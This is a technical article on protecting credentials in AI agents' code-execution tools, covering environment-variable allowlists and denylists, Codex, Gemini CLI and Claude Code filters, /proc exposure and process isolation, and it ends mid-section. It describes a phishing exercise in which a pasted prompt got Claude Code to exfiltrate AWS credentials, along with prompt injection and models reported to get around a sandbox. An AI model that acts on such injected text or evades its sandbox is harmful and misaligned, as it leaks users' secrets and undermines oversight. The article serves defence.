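# Sandboxing Python and Filtering Environment Variables to Protect Credentials in AI Agents' Code-Execution Tools

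## How agent-written code comes to hold credentials

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task with tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a database query. With one common tool, the code tool, the model writes a short program, usually in Python, and the agent immediately runs it and returns the result. The agent program that launches the code is called the host process.

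A host process usually holds credentials, which are values or handles that grant access, such as an API key for the model provider, a database password, a token for a code-hosting account or a private key. The agent needs these for its own work. The code that the model writes seldom needs them, but under the usual defaults it gets many of them anyway, because a new program inherits much of what its launcher had. Sandboxing counters this by enforcing limits on what the running code can read, write, call or connect to. Filtering environment variables, the named text values that a process receives when it starts, also helps by removing keys and passwords before the launcher passes them on.

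### One request, step by step

Language models predict likely text, which is a poor way to do exact arithmetic. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park explains that code execution remedies this by having the model turn the question into a script, which a computer runs to get the answer.

Suppose a user uploads a sales spreadsheet and asks which region grew fastest. The host process sends the question to the model along with a description of the code tool. The model replies with a few lines of Python that load the file and compute the growth rates. A model cannot run code itself, so the host process starts a Python interpreter and gives it the code. The interpreter is a child process, meaning a process that another process started. It runs the code, prints a small table and exits. The host process adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model,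 which either answers the user or writes more code. An agent on a long task may repeat this loop many times with nobody reading the code in between.

A host process written in Python can launch agent-written code with a single call to `subprocess.run`. According to Python's *subprocess* documentation, the function starts a program, waits for it to finish and returns its exit status. With the `capture_output` option, it also returns the program's printed output and error messages, and with `timeout`, it kills the program if it runs too long.

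Products differ in where they run agent-written code. Park, a threat researcher at the security company Trend Micro, examined ChatGPT's data-analysis feature from inside. When a conversation needs code, a container starts, which is a package of processes with their own files. A web server in the container receives Python from ChatGPT's backend, passes it to a Jupyter kernel (a Python process that runs code piece by piece), and returns the result over the same connection. The code's parent process is in the container, away from the backend's secrets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on the developer's own computer, among the developer's files. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a recurring pattern in which the application runs generated code in its own environment, without isolation.

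Returning the code's output to the model matters for secrets as much as launching the code does, because the model usually runs on a provider's servers. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that a sandbox does not change what Claude Code sends to the model, including prompts and the files Claude reads. Printed output is sent the same way, so code that prints a password sends it off the machine and into a transcript without opening a network connection of its own.

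### What the child process inherits

On Linux, one program starts another in two steps. The system call `fork` duplicates the running process, and `execve` then loads the new program into the duplicate. The child process inherits whatever survives both steps.

The environment survives by default. It is a list of strings of the form `NAME=value`, and according to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, a forked child gets a copy of its parent's list. The kernel, the core of the operating system, attaches no meaning to the names. A variable that sets the display language and a variable that holds a database password travel in the same way. Three lines of Python, with a made-up key, are enough to see it:

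```python
import os, subprocess, sys
os.environ["DEMO_KEY"] = "not-a-real-key"
subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-c", "import os; print(os.environ['DEMO_KEY'])"])
```

The second line puts the fake key into the environment of the current process. The third starts a new interpreter, which prints `not-a-real-key` even though nothing in the call mentions the key or the environment. The child also inherits every other variable from its parent. The launcher can prevent this by giving `subprocess.run` an `env` argument with a short list of variables, which Python uses instead of the inherited ones. Without that argument, the child inherits the whole environment, and so does any shell, package installer or other program that the model's code then starts.

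A child process also gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs, as the Linux man page *credentials(7)* describes. The kernel checks these IDs when a process tries to open a file. If a developer runs an agent from an ordinary account, the model's code can therefore open any file that account can open, even if no environment variable points to it. Such files include the private keys in the home directory, the key file of a cloud provider's command-line tool and a project's file of passwords.

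Open files are a partial exception. The Linux man-pages' *fork(2)* specifies that the child receives copies of the parent's file descriptors, the numbered handles a process uses for open files and connections. The child could therefore inherit a database connection that the host process has logged in to. Since version 3.2, Python's `subprocess` has prevented most of this inheritance by default, closing every descriptor except the standard input, output and error streams before the new program starts. A programmer can switch that off or name extra descriptors to keep, and launchers in other languages have their own defaults.

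The child process keeps the host process's network access because neither `fork` nor `execve` removes it. It can reach the same internet addresses, internal company services and programs listening on the local machine as the host process.

The child does not keep the parent's memory, because `execve` replaces it with the new program. A key that the host process keeps only in a Python variable is therefore not passed on at launch, though the child may have other ways to get it. If the host process instead runs the model's code inside itself, for instance with Python's built-in `exec` function, the code shares memory with the keys, and there is no child launch at which to filter anything.

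### Why keys sit in environment variables

Programmers have good reasons to put keys in environment variables. The Twelve-Factor App, a set of rules for building web applications, gives an influential statement of them in *III. Config*. It treats credentials as configuration, the part of an application that varies between a test server and a live one, and says that developers should keep configuration out of the code entirely. Its test is whether they could publish the source code at any moment without exposing a credential. Environment variables meet that test and have practical advantages over configuration files. An operator can change them without touching the code, developers are unlikely to commit them to a shared repository by accident, and they work in every language and operating system.

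Hosting companies built their products around keeping credentials in environment variables. *It's been a while since the Twelve-Factor App was created* notes that most hosting environments let an operator set and change a running application's variables without a new release, which makes it easy to replace an old key. Agents also take credentials from environment variables. Anthropic's *Environment variables*, the reference list for Claude Code, lists `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` as the variable that holds the key the agent uses to call its model. Users can set such variables in their shell before they start Claude Code, which also copies any variables in its settings files into its process environment.

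The custom has long had critics. The documentation of systemd, which starts and supervises services on many Linux systems, calls environment variables problematic for secrets because processes inherit them down the process tree by default, and it offers a separate mechanism for passing credentials. On the project's mailing list, a correspondent objected that inheritance is optional, since a launcher can pass any environment it likes through `execve`, and that other programs under the same account can read password files in the home directory anyway. Poettering (2018), one of systemd's developers, answered in *Environment-variable security?* that the default was the problem, because almost nothing except `su` and `sudo` cleans the environment before passing it on.

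A code tool's launcher can filter the environment variables it passes to the child process, but only if somebody writes the filter, and even a perfect filter leaves credential files in place. The code running in the child process has changed since 2018. The Twelve-Factor App separates configuration from code because configuration varies between installations and code does not. The developers of such an app write its code and intend it to have the keys. In a code tool, the code varies with every request, and no developer has seen it before it runs.

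### Three sources of danger

Inheritance gives the code access to credentials, but a credential leaks only if something causes the code to use that access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the causes into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

A careless user can do harm. For example, a user debugging a failed connection might ask the agent to print its configuration, including a token that then stays in the chat history. Other users run commands they do not understand or ask the agent to skip a check that annoys them. Malice is the larger worry when an organisation offers an agent to the public or to many customers, because the people using the agent do not own the keys.

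A model can also overstep without anyone giving it a bad instruction. It may misread the situation or treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing the task. Anthropic has reported that its own models got around restrictions, including a sandbox, to complete their work. Better models do not clearly reduce this risk, because according to Anthropic they make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. For example, a model that lacks a permission could use a token it finds in the environment.

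Prompt injection is one of the two main ways outside attackers get in. The attacker writes text that gets an agent to follow the attacker's instructions, and puts it where the agent will read it, such as a web page, a spreadsheet, or the description file of a software project. Checking the connector that fetches the text is not enough, because one that passes every malware scan can still load a poisoned file into the model's context. NVIDIA concludes that code written by the model deserves no more trust than the model's input, because the model follows instructions in input that nobody has vetted.

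A poisoned package can attack without deceiving the model. When the model writes an ordinary script that installs or imports the package, the attacker's code runs with access to everything the script inherited. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists malicious dependencies and compromised build scripts, along with prompt injection, as threats that a sandbox should limit. Reviewing the model's Python before running it would not reveal this attack, because the harmful code is in the package.

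### The phishing exercise of February 2026

These sources can combine, as they did in a controlled internal exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a ready-to-paste prompt, casually asking "can you run this for me?" The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its set-up steps included a request to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

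Model-level defences include the model's training, its standing instructions and classifiers, which are separate models that detect suspicious requests or actions. Anthropic's defences of this kind are based on the user's intent and check for signs that something else is steering the agent. Here the user had supplied the instruction to send the file, so it looked like what the user wanted, and a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would also have sent the file.

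The company also reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and the rate rose to 5 or 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a defence that works well against hostile text from outside can evidently fail when a trusted person pastes the text in. Asking the user to approve each step is also a weak remedy, because Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of such requests, and in this case the agent would have been asking someone the attacker had already persuaded.

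All 25 runs used one prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked and is not a success rate for phishing in general. That hardly matters for a credential, since one success is enough to lose it. The keys were in a file, which the agent could open because it ran under the employee's account, so even filtering out every environment variable would not have protected them.

### Kinds of boundary, and the two steps of a leak

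Anthropic's deployment guide defines a security boundary as something that separates components with different trust levels. Builders of code tools use three kinds. A language-level restriction is a limit that the Python interpreter or a check on the source code enforces inside the process being limited. Process isolation is a set of limits that the operating system's kernel places on an ordinary process. The third kind runs the code in a separate system, either a container, which has its own files and its own view of the machine but shares the host's kernel, or a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

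Even a strong sandbox does not protect a key from the code inside it if the launcher puts the key there too. Claude Code's cloud sessions, for example, run in isolated virtual machines, but the values a user configures become environment variables that any command in the session can read. Anthropic tells users not to put API keys in them.

To steal a credential, code must read it and then send it somewhere the thief can collect it. A defender can block either step independently. In the phishing exercise, a file rule blocking access to the Amazon credentials would have stopped the read, and a rule on outgoing connections would have stopped the send, regardless of how the model interpreted the user's wishes. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands, which is off by default, has independent layers for files and the network.

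Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both filesystem and network isolation. A hijacked agent can send out the private keys it finds if the network is open, and if files are open it can tamper with the system around it until it escapes and gains network access. Default settings often rely mainly on one of the two. In an earlier edition of Anthropic's Claude Code guide, *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, which leaves the network rules to protect almost everything on the disk. Code can still leak what it reads through any destination those rules permit, and printed output still goes back to the model.

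Stopping code from reading a known credential protects it better than stopping the code from sending data out, because a key that never enters the sandbox cannot leave it by an unforeseen route. Blocking outbound data covers secrets nobody has identified, such as a token that a colleague pasted into a notebook and forgot.

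## Choosing which environment variables the code receives

A launcher can build the child process's environment using an allowlist or a denylist. With an allowlist, it starts with an empty environment and adds the variables the code needs. With a denylist, it copies its own environment and removes the variables that look secret. A denylist therefore passes on any variable that nobody thought to list, while an allowlist leaves it out.

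Either filter controls only the variables that the launcher passes to the code. The code may still be able to read another process's environment through the operating system, and preventing this takes a separate defence.

### Both designs in Python

This launcher uses an allowlist:

```python
import subprocess, sys, tempfile

code = "import os; print(sorted(os.environ))"
with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as scratch:
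    env = {"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin", "HOME": scratch, "LANG": "C.UTF-8"}
    subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-c", code], env=env, cwd=scratch)
```

The `code` string stands in for whatever the model wrote, and it prints the name of every environment variable it receives. On Linux the output is `['HOME', 'LANG', 'PATH']`, however many keys the host process has.

The launcher sets the three values itself instead of copying them from its own environment. `PATH` lists the directories the system searches for programs. The host's list may include a directory that agent-written code can write to, where code from an earlier run could have left a program named after a common tool. Programs use `HOME` to find the user's files. Pointing it to an empty directory keeps ordinary libraries from loading credential files from the real home directory. Omitting `HOME` works less well, because Python then looks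 up the real home directory in the system's account records. In either case, hostile code can still open the files by their full path if the account has permission to read them.

A denylist needs about as much code:

```python
import os, subprocess, sys

code = "import os; print(sorted(os.environ))"
suspect = ("KEY", "SECRET", "TOKEN")
env = {name: value for name, value in os.environ.items()
       if not any(word in name.upper() for word in suspect)}
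subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-c", code], env=env)
```

Here the output depends on the machine. On a developer's laptop it may include dozens of names, and someone has to read them all to know whether a credential got through.

An auditor should also look for calls that appear to filter the environment but don't. `env={**os.environ, "MODE": "batch"}` sets one variable but also passes everything else in the parent's environment. `env=allowed or None` filters correctly unless `allowed` is empty. Python treats an empty dictionary as false, so the expression evaluates to `None`, which makes `subprocess` pass the full environment. The older function `os.system` has no `env` argument, so any command it starts inherits the full environment.

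### What Python needs in order to start

On Linux, a Python interpreter launched by its full path (`sys.executable`) normally needs no environment variables. However, an installation that keeps its shared libraries in an unusual directory may need `LD_LIBRARY_PATH`, and code that starts other programs by name should have a sensible `PATH`. With `env={}`, the test program above still prints one name, `LC_CTYPE`, because Python 3.7 and later set that variable when they find no language settings and switch to UTF-8. This is harmless, but it will cause a test that expects an empty list to fail.

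Windows needs `SYSTEMROOT`, the location of the Windows directory. When Python's own test suite starts an interpreter with a clean environment, it keeps this one variable, and a comment in the code gives the reason: Windows requires it to start Python. The allowlist launcher should copy it (after importing `os`):

```python
if os.name == "nt":
    env["SYSTEMROOT"] = os.environ["SYSTEMROOT"]
```

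Code usually needs a few more variables to do useful work on Windows. `TEMP` and `TMP` set where programs put temporary files, `USERPROFILE` is the equivalent of `HOME`, `COMSPEC` gives the location of the command shell, and `PATHEXT` lists the extensions that mark a file as a program. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a problem with missing variables in its MCP servers, separate programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI's *fix(windows-path): preserve PATH order; include core env vars* made sure that those servers receive `PATHEXT`, `COMSPEC` and `SYSTEMROOT` along with `PATH`.

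Projects differ on the minimum set of variables to pass. zagens-cli, a third-party program with a port of Codex's filter, includes `LANG`, `LC_ALL` and `LC_CTYPE` in its core variables on Linux, while an earlier version of Codex's own list has no language settings. A builder can start with any such list and test it against the programs the code will use.

### Codex's rules

Codex users control the filter through a section of the configuration file named `shell_environment_policy`. It governs the environment of any subprocess that Codex launches, as OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains, including commands that the model proposes. The order of evaluation is plain in agcodex_core's *exec_env.rs*, a source file from a fork of Codex, meaning a separately maintained copy:

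1. `inherit` picks the starting set. `all` copies the parent's environment, `none` starts empty, and `core` keeps nine names: `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `USER`, `USERNAME`, `TMPDIR`, `TEMP` and `TMP`.
2. The name filter removes every variable whose name contains `KEY`, `SECRET` or `TOKEN`, in capitals or not, unless `ignore_default_excludes` is true.
3. `exclude` removes names that match the user's own patterns, such as `AWS_*`.
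4. `set` adds variables with values the user has written, replacing any inherited ones of the same name.
5. `include_only`, if the user has filled it in, removes everything that does not match its patterns.

Because `include_only` runs last, it can delete a variable that the user has just set. OpenAI's example in *Advanced Configuration* has this flaw. It starts from `none`, sets `PATH` and `MY_FLAG`, and then limits the result to `PATH` and `HOME`. Given the order above, the command receives only `PATH`, because `MY_FLAG` is not on the final list and `HOME` was never set. In May 2026, a comment in OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* said that values from `set` always take precedence. A newer sample corrects this and warns that include filters can still remove them.

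The order also means that `include_only` cannot restore variables the name filter has removed, so a user who lists `GITHUB_TOKEN` there while the filter is on still does not get it. `set` can restore the variable because it runs after the removals.

OpenAI has changed the defaults three times, first to pass less and then twice to pass more. Before May 2025, every command that Codex ran received `OPENAI_API_KEY`. That month, OpenAI's *feat*, a commit named with the shorthand for "new feature", introduced the policy, made `core` the default and turned the name filter on. In August 2025, a later commit with the same label, Bolin's (2025) *feat*, changed the default to `all` but left the name filter on. The May 2026 sample still has that combination. A newer sample, OpenAI's Chinese-language *示例配置*, was published by September 2026 and has its settings and comments in English. It keeps `all` but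 lists true as the default for `ignore_default_excludes`, so the name filter is now off unless the user turns it on.

By the newest documented defaults, then, Codex passes on the whole environment. Anyone relying on the filter should write `ignore_default_excludes = false` explicitly, because an installation that merely omits the line behaves differently from one release to another. The newer sample also replaces the two pattern lists with a single table, in which "include" entries form an allowlist:

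```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "all"
ignore_default_excludes = false

[shell_environment_policy.filters]
"PATH" = "include"
"HOME" = "include"
"LANG" = "include"
```

Despite `inherit = "all"`, this passes at most three variables. OpenAI advises against mixing the new table with the old `exclude` and `include_only` lists in one configuration layer.

Login shells and project configuration files can also undo a careful filter. Codex lets its shell tools start login shells by default. A login shell runs the user's profile scripts, where many developers set their keys, so it may restore variables that the filter removed. Setting `allow_login_shell` to false prevents this. Codex also reads a `.codex/config.toml` inside any project the user has marked as trusted, and the file closest to the working directory takes precedence. OpenAI lists the settings that a project file may not override,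 such as the model provider's address, but the environment policy is not among them. A trusted project can therefore loosen the filter for everyone who opens it.

The policy filters the environment of shell commands, so it also would not stop Codex itself from sending a credential to an MCP server. An MCP entry can name a variable whose value Codex sends to the server as a login token. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) nevertheless calls the policy a primary defence against attacks like those enabled by a vulnerability disclosed in March 2026, which let crafted MCP server configurations harvest GitHub tokens from environment variables.

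### Gemini CLI's and Claude Code's rules

Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, examines values as well as names. In its source code as of early 2026, the filter is off unless the user enables `security.environmentVariableRedaction`. When it is on, Gemini CLI goes through these rules for each variable and stops at the first that applies:

1. The user's `allowed` list passes the variable.
2. The user's `blocked` list removes it.
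3. A built-in list of ordinary system variables, including `PATH`, `HOME` and `LANG`, passes it, as does any name that begins with `GEMINI_CLI_`.
4. A built-in list of specific names, including `DATABASE_URL`, `DB_URI` and `CONNECTION_STRING`, removes it.
5. A name containing `TOKEN`, `SECRET`, `PASSWORD`, `PASSWD`, `KEY`, `AUTH`, `CREDENTIAL`, `CREDS`, `PRIVATE` or `CERT` leads to removal.
6. A value that resembles a known kind of secret leads to removal. The patterns cover private keys, web addresses with a user name and password in them, GitHub tokens, Amazon access key IDs and several others.
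7. Whatever remains passes.

Checking values catches a GitHub token stored under a harmless-looking variable name, but it works only for secrets with a recognisable format, so it misses ordinary passwords. The URL pattern covers only web, file-transfer and mail URLs, so a PostgreSQL URL containing a password gets through the filter if its variable has a name like `REPORTS_DB`.

Gemini CLI always filters environment variables inside GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated jobs on code repositories, even if the user hasn't turned filtering on. There it also removes every variable still undecided after the fourth rule, which makes the filter an allowlist. In this setting, strangers can often supply the text that the agent reads, and the job holds valuable tokens.

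Claude Code starts from full inheritance. If the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1, it strips Anthropic's own credentials and those of cloud providers from the processes it launches, and keeps them for its own calls to the model. This closes the hole that matters to every user, since every Claude Code installation needs some way to log in to a model. It does not attempt to recognise secrets in general, and a database password is outside its scope. For those, a user can add deny entries to the settings, each of which withholds one named variable from sandboxed commands. Both mechanisms only remove variables, so their order does not affect the result. (A related setting masks a variable and lets code use a credential without seeing it.)

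An auditor has to check several files because Claude Code takes settings from the user's own file, two project files, and a managed file that an organisation deploys. Anthropic's *settings reference* lists which of these files may contain each key.

### Twelve variables under three rules

Suppose the host process has twelve variables. Four are harmless: `PATH`, `HOME`, `LANG` and `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT`. The other eight grant access to something. For example, `DATABASE_URL` and `HTTPS_PROXY` hold the addresses of a database and a company proxy, each with a password in it, and `DEPLOY_PW` holds the password for a deployment server. `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` holds the location of a socket and no secret text, but a process that can use the socket can log in as the user, because a helper program on the other end signs logins with the user's private keys.

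The table shows the results of applying Codex's name filter (switched on, with `inherit` set to `all`), Gemini CLI's rules (switched on, outside GitHub Actions), and an allowlist of `PATH`, `HOME` and `LANG`.

| Variable | KEY/SECRET/TOKEN filter | Gemini CLI | Three-name allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PATH` | passes | passes | passes |
| `HOME` | passes | passes | passes |
| `LANG` | passes | passes | passes |
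| `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT` | removed | removed | removed |
| `OPENAI_API_KEY` | removed | removed | removed |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | removed | removed | removed |
| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | removed | removed | removed |
| `PGPASSWORD` | **passes** | removed | removed |
| `DATABASE_URL` | **passes** | removed | removed |
| `HTTPS_PROXY` | **passes** | removed | removed |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` | **passes** | removed | removed |
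| `DEPLOY_PW` | **passes** | **passes** | removed |
| Secrets that pass | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Harmless variables lost | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The name filter stops the three keys whose names follow the usual convention and misses everything else, even `PGPASSWORD`, the standard variable for a PostgreSQL password. Gemini CLI's longer list catches `PGPASSWORD` by the word `PASSWORD`, `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` by the word `AUTH`, and the proxy password by the form of the address. It blocks `DATABASE_URL` by its specific name. It misses `DEPLOY_PW` because the abbreviation is not on the list and the value could be any string.

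All three rules drop `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT`, the denylists because "keyboard" begins with "key" and the allowlist because the name isn't on it. This tie makes the allowlist look somewhat better than it should, because a real developer's environment may contain dozens of harmless variables, most of which a denylist would keep and a three-name allowlist would drop. However, the eight secrets are relatively easy for the denylists to catch, since most have well-known names. If an organisation named its credentials after internal projects, more of them would get past the denylists.

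The results are worse when each product's filter is left in its default state. Under its newest documented defaults, Codex passes all twelve variables to the code, as Gemini CLI did on a developer's machine in early 2026.

### Variables that change behaviour

Some variables that hold no secrets still matter because they change what a program does. `PYTHONPATH` lists directories that Python searches for modules before it searches the standard library. If one of those directories contains a file named `json.py`, a script that imports `json` may run that file instead of Python's own module. `LD_PRELOAD` lists libraries that Linux loads into nearly any program before any other libraries, and code in them can replace functions the program normally uses.

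Variables such as `LD_PRELOAD` are dangerous when they reach a program more trusted than the sandboxed code. They add little risk in the sandboxed code itself, which can already do whatever they would make it do. A launcher often starts a small wrapper first, which sets up the sandbox and then starts Python inside it. If an attacker has set `LD_PRELOAD` in the wrapper's environment, the attacker's library loads into the wrapper before any limit is in force. A helper that runs outside the sandbox after the code has finished, for instance to collect its files, is exposed in the same way. A Codex change for FreeBSD and OpenBSD, recorded in the project's *Commit Graph*, protects Codex's own process by clearing all variables that begin with `LD_` before the main program starts. It also disables core dumps, the files in which a crashing program leaves a copy of its memory.

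Some code tools let the model supply environment variables along with its code, so an attacker can choose those variables through prompt injection. In Cloudflare's sandbox product, a process gets its environment from the container image, the `setEnvVars` method and an option on the individual launch. A launcher that takes variables from several places should merge them first and apply its allowlist last, as Codex does by running `include_only` after `set`. It should also give the sandbox's wrapper its own fixed environment.

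Proxy settings belong to both groups. `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` route programs' web traffic through another machine, and they often contain a password. Removing them can cut off the code's network access on a company machine that has no direct internet connection. Copying them exposes any password they contain, and letting the model choose them can send traffic through an attacker's server. The launcher should set them to the address of the sandbox's intended proxy, without a password. Many programs also read the lower-case forms, such as `https_proxy`, which a filter that compares exact names can miss.

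Package installer settings need the same care. `PIP_INDEX_URL` sets the address from which pip, Python's package installer, downloads packages. A private package server often requires a password in that address. If an attacker set the address, pip would install the attacker's code.

Denylists handle this group badly because none of these names looks like a credential. A filter that checks for secrets passes them all unless someone adds each name to the list. An allowlist drops them by default, so the person writing it doesn't need to know what they do.

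### Python's isolated mode

Python's `-E` command-line option makes the interpreter ignore every environment variable whose name begins with `PYTHON`, including `PYTHONPATH` and `PYTHONHOME`, which sets the location of the standard library. The `-I` option, called isolated mode, does the same and also stops Python from searching for modules in the user's personal package directory or the script's directory (the working directory, for code passed with `-c`).

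The working directory matters in a code tool because it usually holds the user's uploads. Without `-I`, an uploaded file named `statistics.py` would take the place of Python's own `statistics` module the next time a script imported it. A launcher turns the mode on with one more item in the list:

```python
subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-I", "-c", code], env=env, cwd=scratch)
```

One drawback is that the model's code can no longer import a helper module it saved to the working directory. To fix this, the launcher can start the code with a line that appends the directory to `sys.path`. Python searches that list in order, so an appended directory comes after the standard library and cannot replace its modules. Options that a builder normally sets through variables also have to move to the command line, such as `-u` instead of `PYTHONUNBUFFERED` for unbuffered output.

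Isolated mode (`-I`) protects the interpreter from its environment but, despite its name, does not sandbox the code. A script run under `-I` can still read all of `os.environ`, including variables that begin with `PYTHON`, and can still open files and connections. The option also has no effect on `LD_PRELOAD`, because the system loads those libraries before Python processes its options. If the script starts a second interpreter through the shell, that interpreter runs without `-I` unless the script passes the option. Isolated mode is worth using, but only in addition to an allowlist.

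### The case for denylists

Codex gave up its allowlist after three months, even though an allowlist should leak less. Bolin explained that the `core` default had been "too clever" and that users could control the environment themselves by choosing what they pass to Codex when they start it. The underlying worry is that a coding agent compiles and tests other people's software, which can depend on variables that no general list would include. On Windows, for example, zagens-cli checks for eight variables that belong to Microsoft's compiler tools, including `LIB`, `INCLUDE` and `VCINSTALLDIR`. Java, Go and Android projects have their own variables.

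A missing variable can also be hard to diagnose, because the error may appear several programs down the call chain, and the agent may spend a long time trying to fix working code. A user who runs into this often enough will turn the filter off. A denylist that removes the best-known keys and breaks few builds may therefore protect users better overall than an allowlist that half of them disable.

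That argument is somewhat persuasive for a coding agent on a developer's machine, but hardly at all for a code tool that analyses spreadsheets, where the scripts are short, the builder chooses the packages, and three or four variables are enough. Denylists also break tools. Vaughan describes tools that failed silently because Codex's name filter had removed tokens they needed. Any filter that successfully removes credentials will break a tool that needs one, and the remedy is to give the tool only that credential or find a way for it to work without one.

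Bolin's suggestion that users control what they pass to Codex helps only when the agent itself doesn't need the variable. A user who has logged in through a stored file can start Codex without a key in the environment. This doesn't work if the agent reads its key from `OPENAI_API_KEY`, because the host process needs the key while the model's code should run without it, and only the launcher between them can remove it.

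Mistakes in an allowlist are also more likely to be corrected than mistakes in a denylist. If an allowlist omits a variable that a program needs, the program stops working, somebody complains, and the builder adds the name. Everything still works when a denylist omits a credential, so the credential may stay exposed for years. New credentials increase this difference, because a denylist written today will pass `PAYROLL_LOGIN` if a colleague adds it to the host next month.

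Codex uses an allowlist for MCP servers, where the burden on users is lighter. These servers receive a short default set of variables, and users can add others by name with the per-server `env_vars` setting, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. The first example of a command environment in OpenAI's *Config basics* is also an allowlist, containing `PATH` and `HOME`.

The same arrangement of a short base list for everyone and a few additional names for each project or tool can keep builds working. Bernstein, a program that coordinates several coding agents, works this way. According to Bernstein's *env isolation*, one function builds the filtered environment from a base allowlist, and each agent's adapter adds the names that agent needs. The developers test this in two ways. One test sets `DATABASE_URL` and `MY_API_KEY`, launches an adapter that adds only `MY_API_KEY`, and fails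 unless `MY_API_KEY` is passed through and `DATABASE_URL` is not. Another checks every registered adapter and fails if a new one doesn't pass a filtered environment, which is the mistake most likely to occur as a project grows.

A builder can find the variables a build needs by running it with the base list, adding the missing variable that caused the first error, and repeating. If the launcher logs the names of the variables it dropped, but never their values, a developer with a broken build can quickly see the likely cause. Name and value patterns such as Gemini CLI's are still useful for checking the finished allowlist. They won't find every secret, but they can catch some, such as a password in the value of an allowed `PIP_INDEX_URL`.

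## Closing the other paths to the same credentials

Even with a strict allowlist, model-written code can often find the same keys elsewhere on the machine, in the records of other processes, in files, in shell start-up scripts, behind sockets and in saved output. Running the code under its own user account, rather than the host process's, restricts access through several of these paths.

### Starting environments in /proc

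On Linux, each process has a file, `/proc/<pid>/environ`, that contains the environment the process had when its current program started, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026). If an operator starts the agent with `OPENAI_API_KEY` set, the agent's file contains the key. Code that can open this file can read the key even if the code's own environment is empty.

Deleting the variable after start-up doesn't help, because the file does not reflect later changes. In Python, `del os.environ[...]` removes the entry from the list that programs consult but normally leaves the original text in the memory that the kernel shows in the record. This command uses a made-up key, and `/proc/self` is the process's own directory:

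```sh
DEMO_KEY=not-a-real-key python3 -c '
import os
del os.environ["DEMO_KEY"]
print("DEMO_KEY" in os.environ)
print(b"DEMO_KEY" in open("/proc/self/environ", "rb").read())'
```

It prints `False` and then `True`. If the host process instead reads a key from a protected file after it starts, the key never enters the host's record, but it does enter the record of any child process that receives it as an environment variable.

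Before the kernel lets one process open another's record, it runs a check that it also uses for debuggers. The Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* gives the full algorithm, which for this file comes down to five steps:

1. A process may always read its own record.
2. Otherwise, the reader's user and group IDs must match all of the target's.
3. The target must be "dumpable", an attribute that also controls whether the kernel may save the process's memory after a crash. Ordinary programs are dumpable.
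4. The reader and the target must be in the same user namespace (a separate set of user IDs and privileges), and the reader must hold every special privilege that the target holds.
5. No additional security module may object.

A reading process with `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` in the target's user namespace is exempt from steps 2 to 4. Code that an ordinary host process starts with a plain `subprocess.run` passes every step without that privilege, as does code running in the same container as the agent when both run as root. Anthropic's deployment guide places Claude Code itself inside the boundary, which protects the rest of the computer but leaves the agent's own key inside with the code.

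Yama, a security module found on many Linux systems, does not close this path. Its default setting stops a process from attaching a debugger to anything except its own descendants, so the code cannot use one to search the host's memory for keys. But Yama restricts only operations that the kernel classes as "attach", and the kernel classes opening `environ` as a "read".

### Separate users, namespaces, hidepid and the non-dumpable flag

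Running the code under its own account makes the check fail at step 2 for every process that belongs to the user. Python has supported this directly since version 3.9:

```python
subprocess.run([sys.executable, "-I", "-c", code], env=env, cwd=scratch,
               user="agentcode", group="agentcode", extra_groups=[])
```

The launcher needs root privileges to switch accounts, which is reasonable on a server but awkward on a laptop. It must also give the new account access to the scratch directory. If two customers' sessions share the `agentcode` account, each can read the other's records, so a service with many users needs a separate account for each session or some other boundary between sessions.

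A process namespace gives the code its own view of the process table, which excludes the host's processes. The sandbox must also mount a fresh `/proc` for the namespace, because the old one would still list those processes. According to OpenAI (2026), Codex uses bubblewrap, a Linux sandboxing program, to create separate mount, process and network namespaces.

The wrapper that sets up a namespace often stays inside it as the first process, and the sandboxed code may be able to read the wrapper's environment variables. The launcher should therefore filter the wrapper's environment as well as the code's. The third-party launcher deerbox does this by starting the whole sandbox with an empty environment and adding only the variables on an allowlist.

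The `hidepid` mount option for `/proc` does not protect a host process from a code tool running under the same account. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc(5)*, value 1 blocks access to other users' process directories and value 2 also hides them, but neither restricts access to the same user's processes. The option is still useful when the tool has a separate account, because without it one user can read another's command lines, and some programs take passwords as arguments. A kernel patch archived by Openwall (2020) adds value 4, which shows only the processes that the process reading `/proc` could inspect with a debugger, but these still include an ordinary host process under the same account.

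The host process can also mark itself as non-dumpable, which makes the check fail at step 3 even for code under the same account:

```python
import ctypes
libc = ctypes.CDLL(None, use_errno=True)
if libc.prctl(4, 0, 0, 0, 0) != 0:        # 4 is PR_SET_DUMPABLE
    raise OSError(ctypes.get_errno(), "could not protect this process")
```

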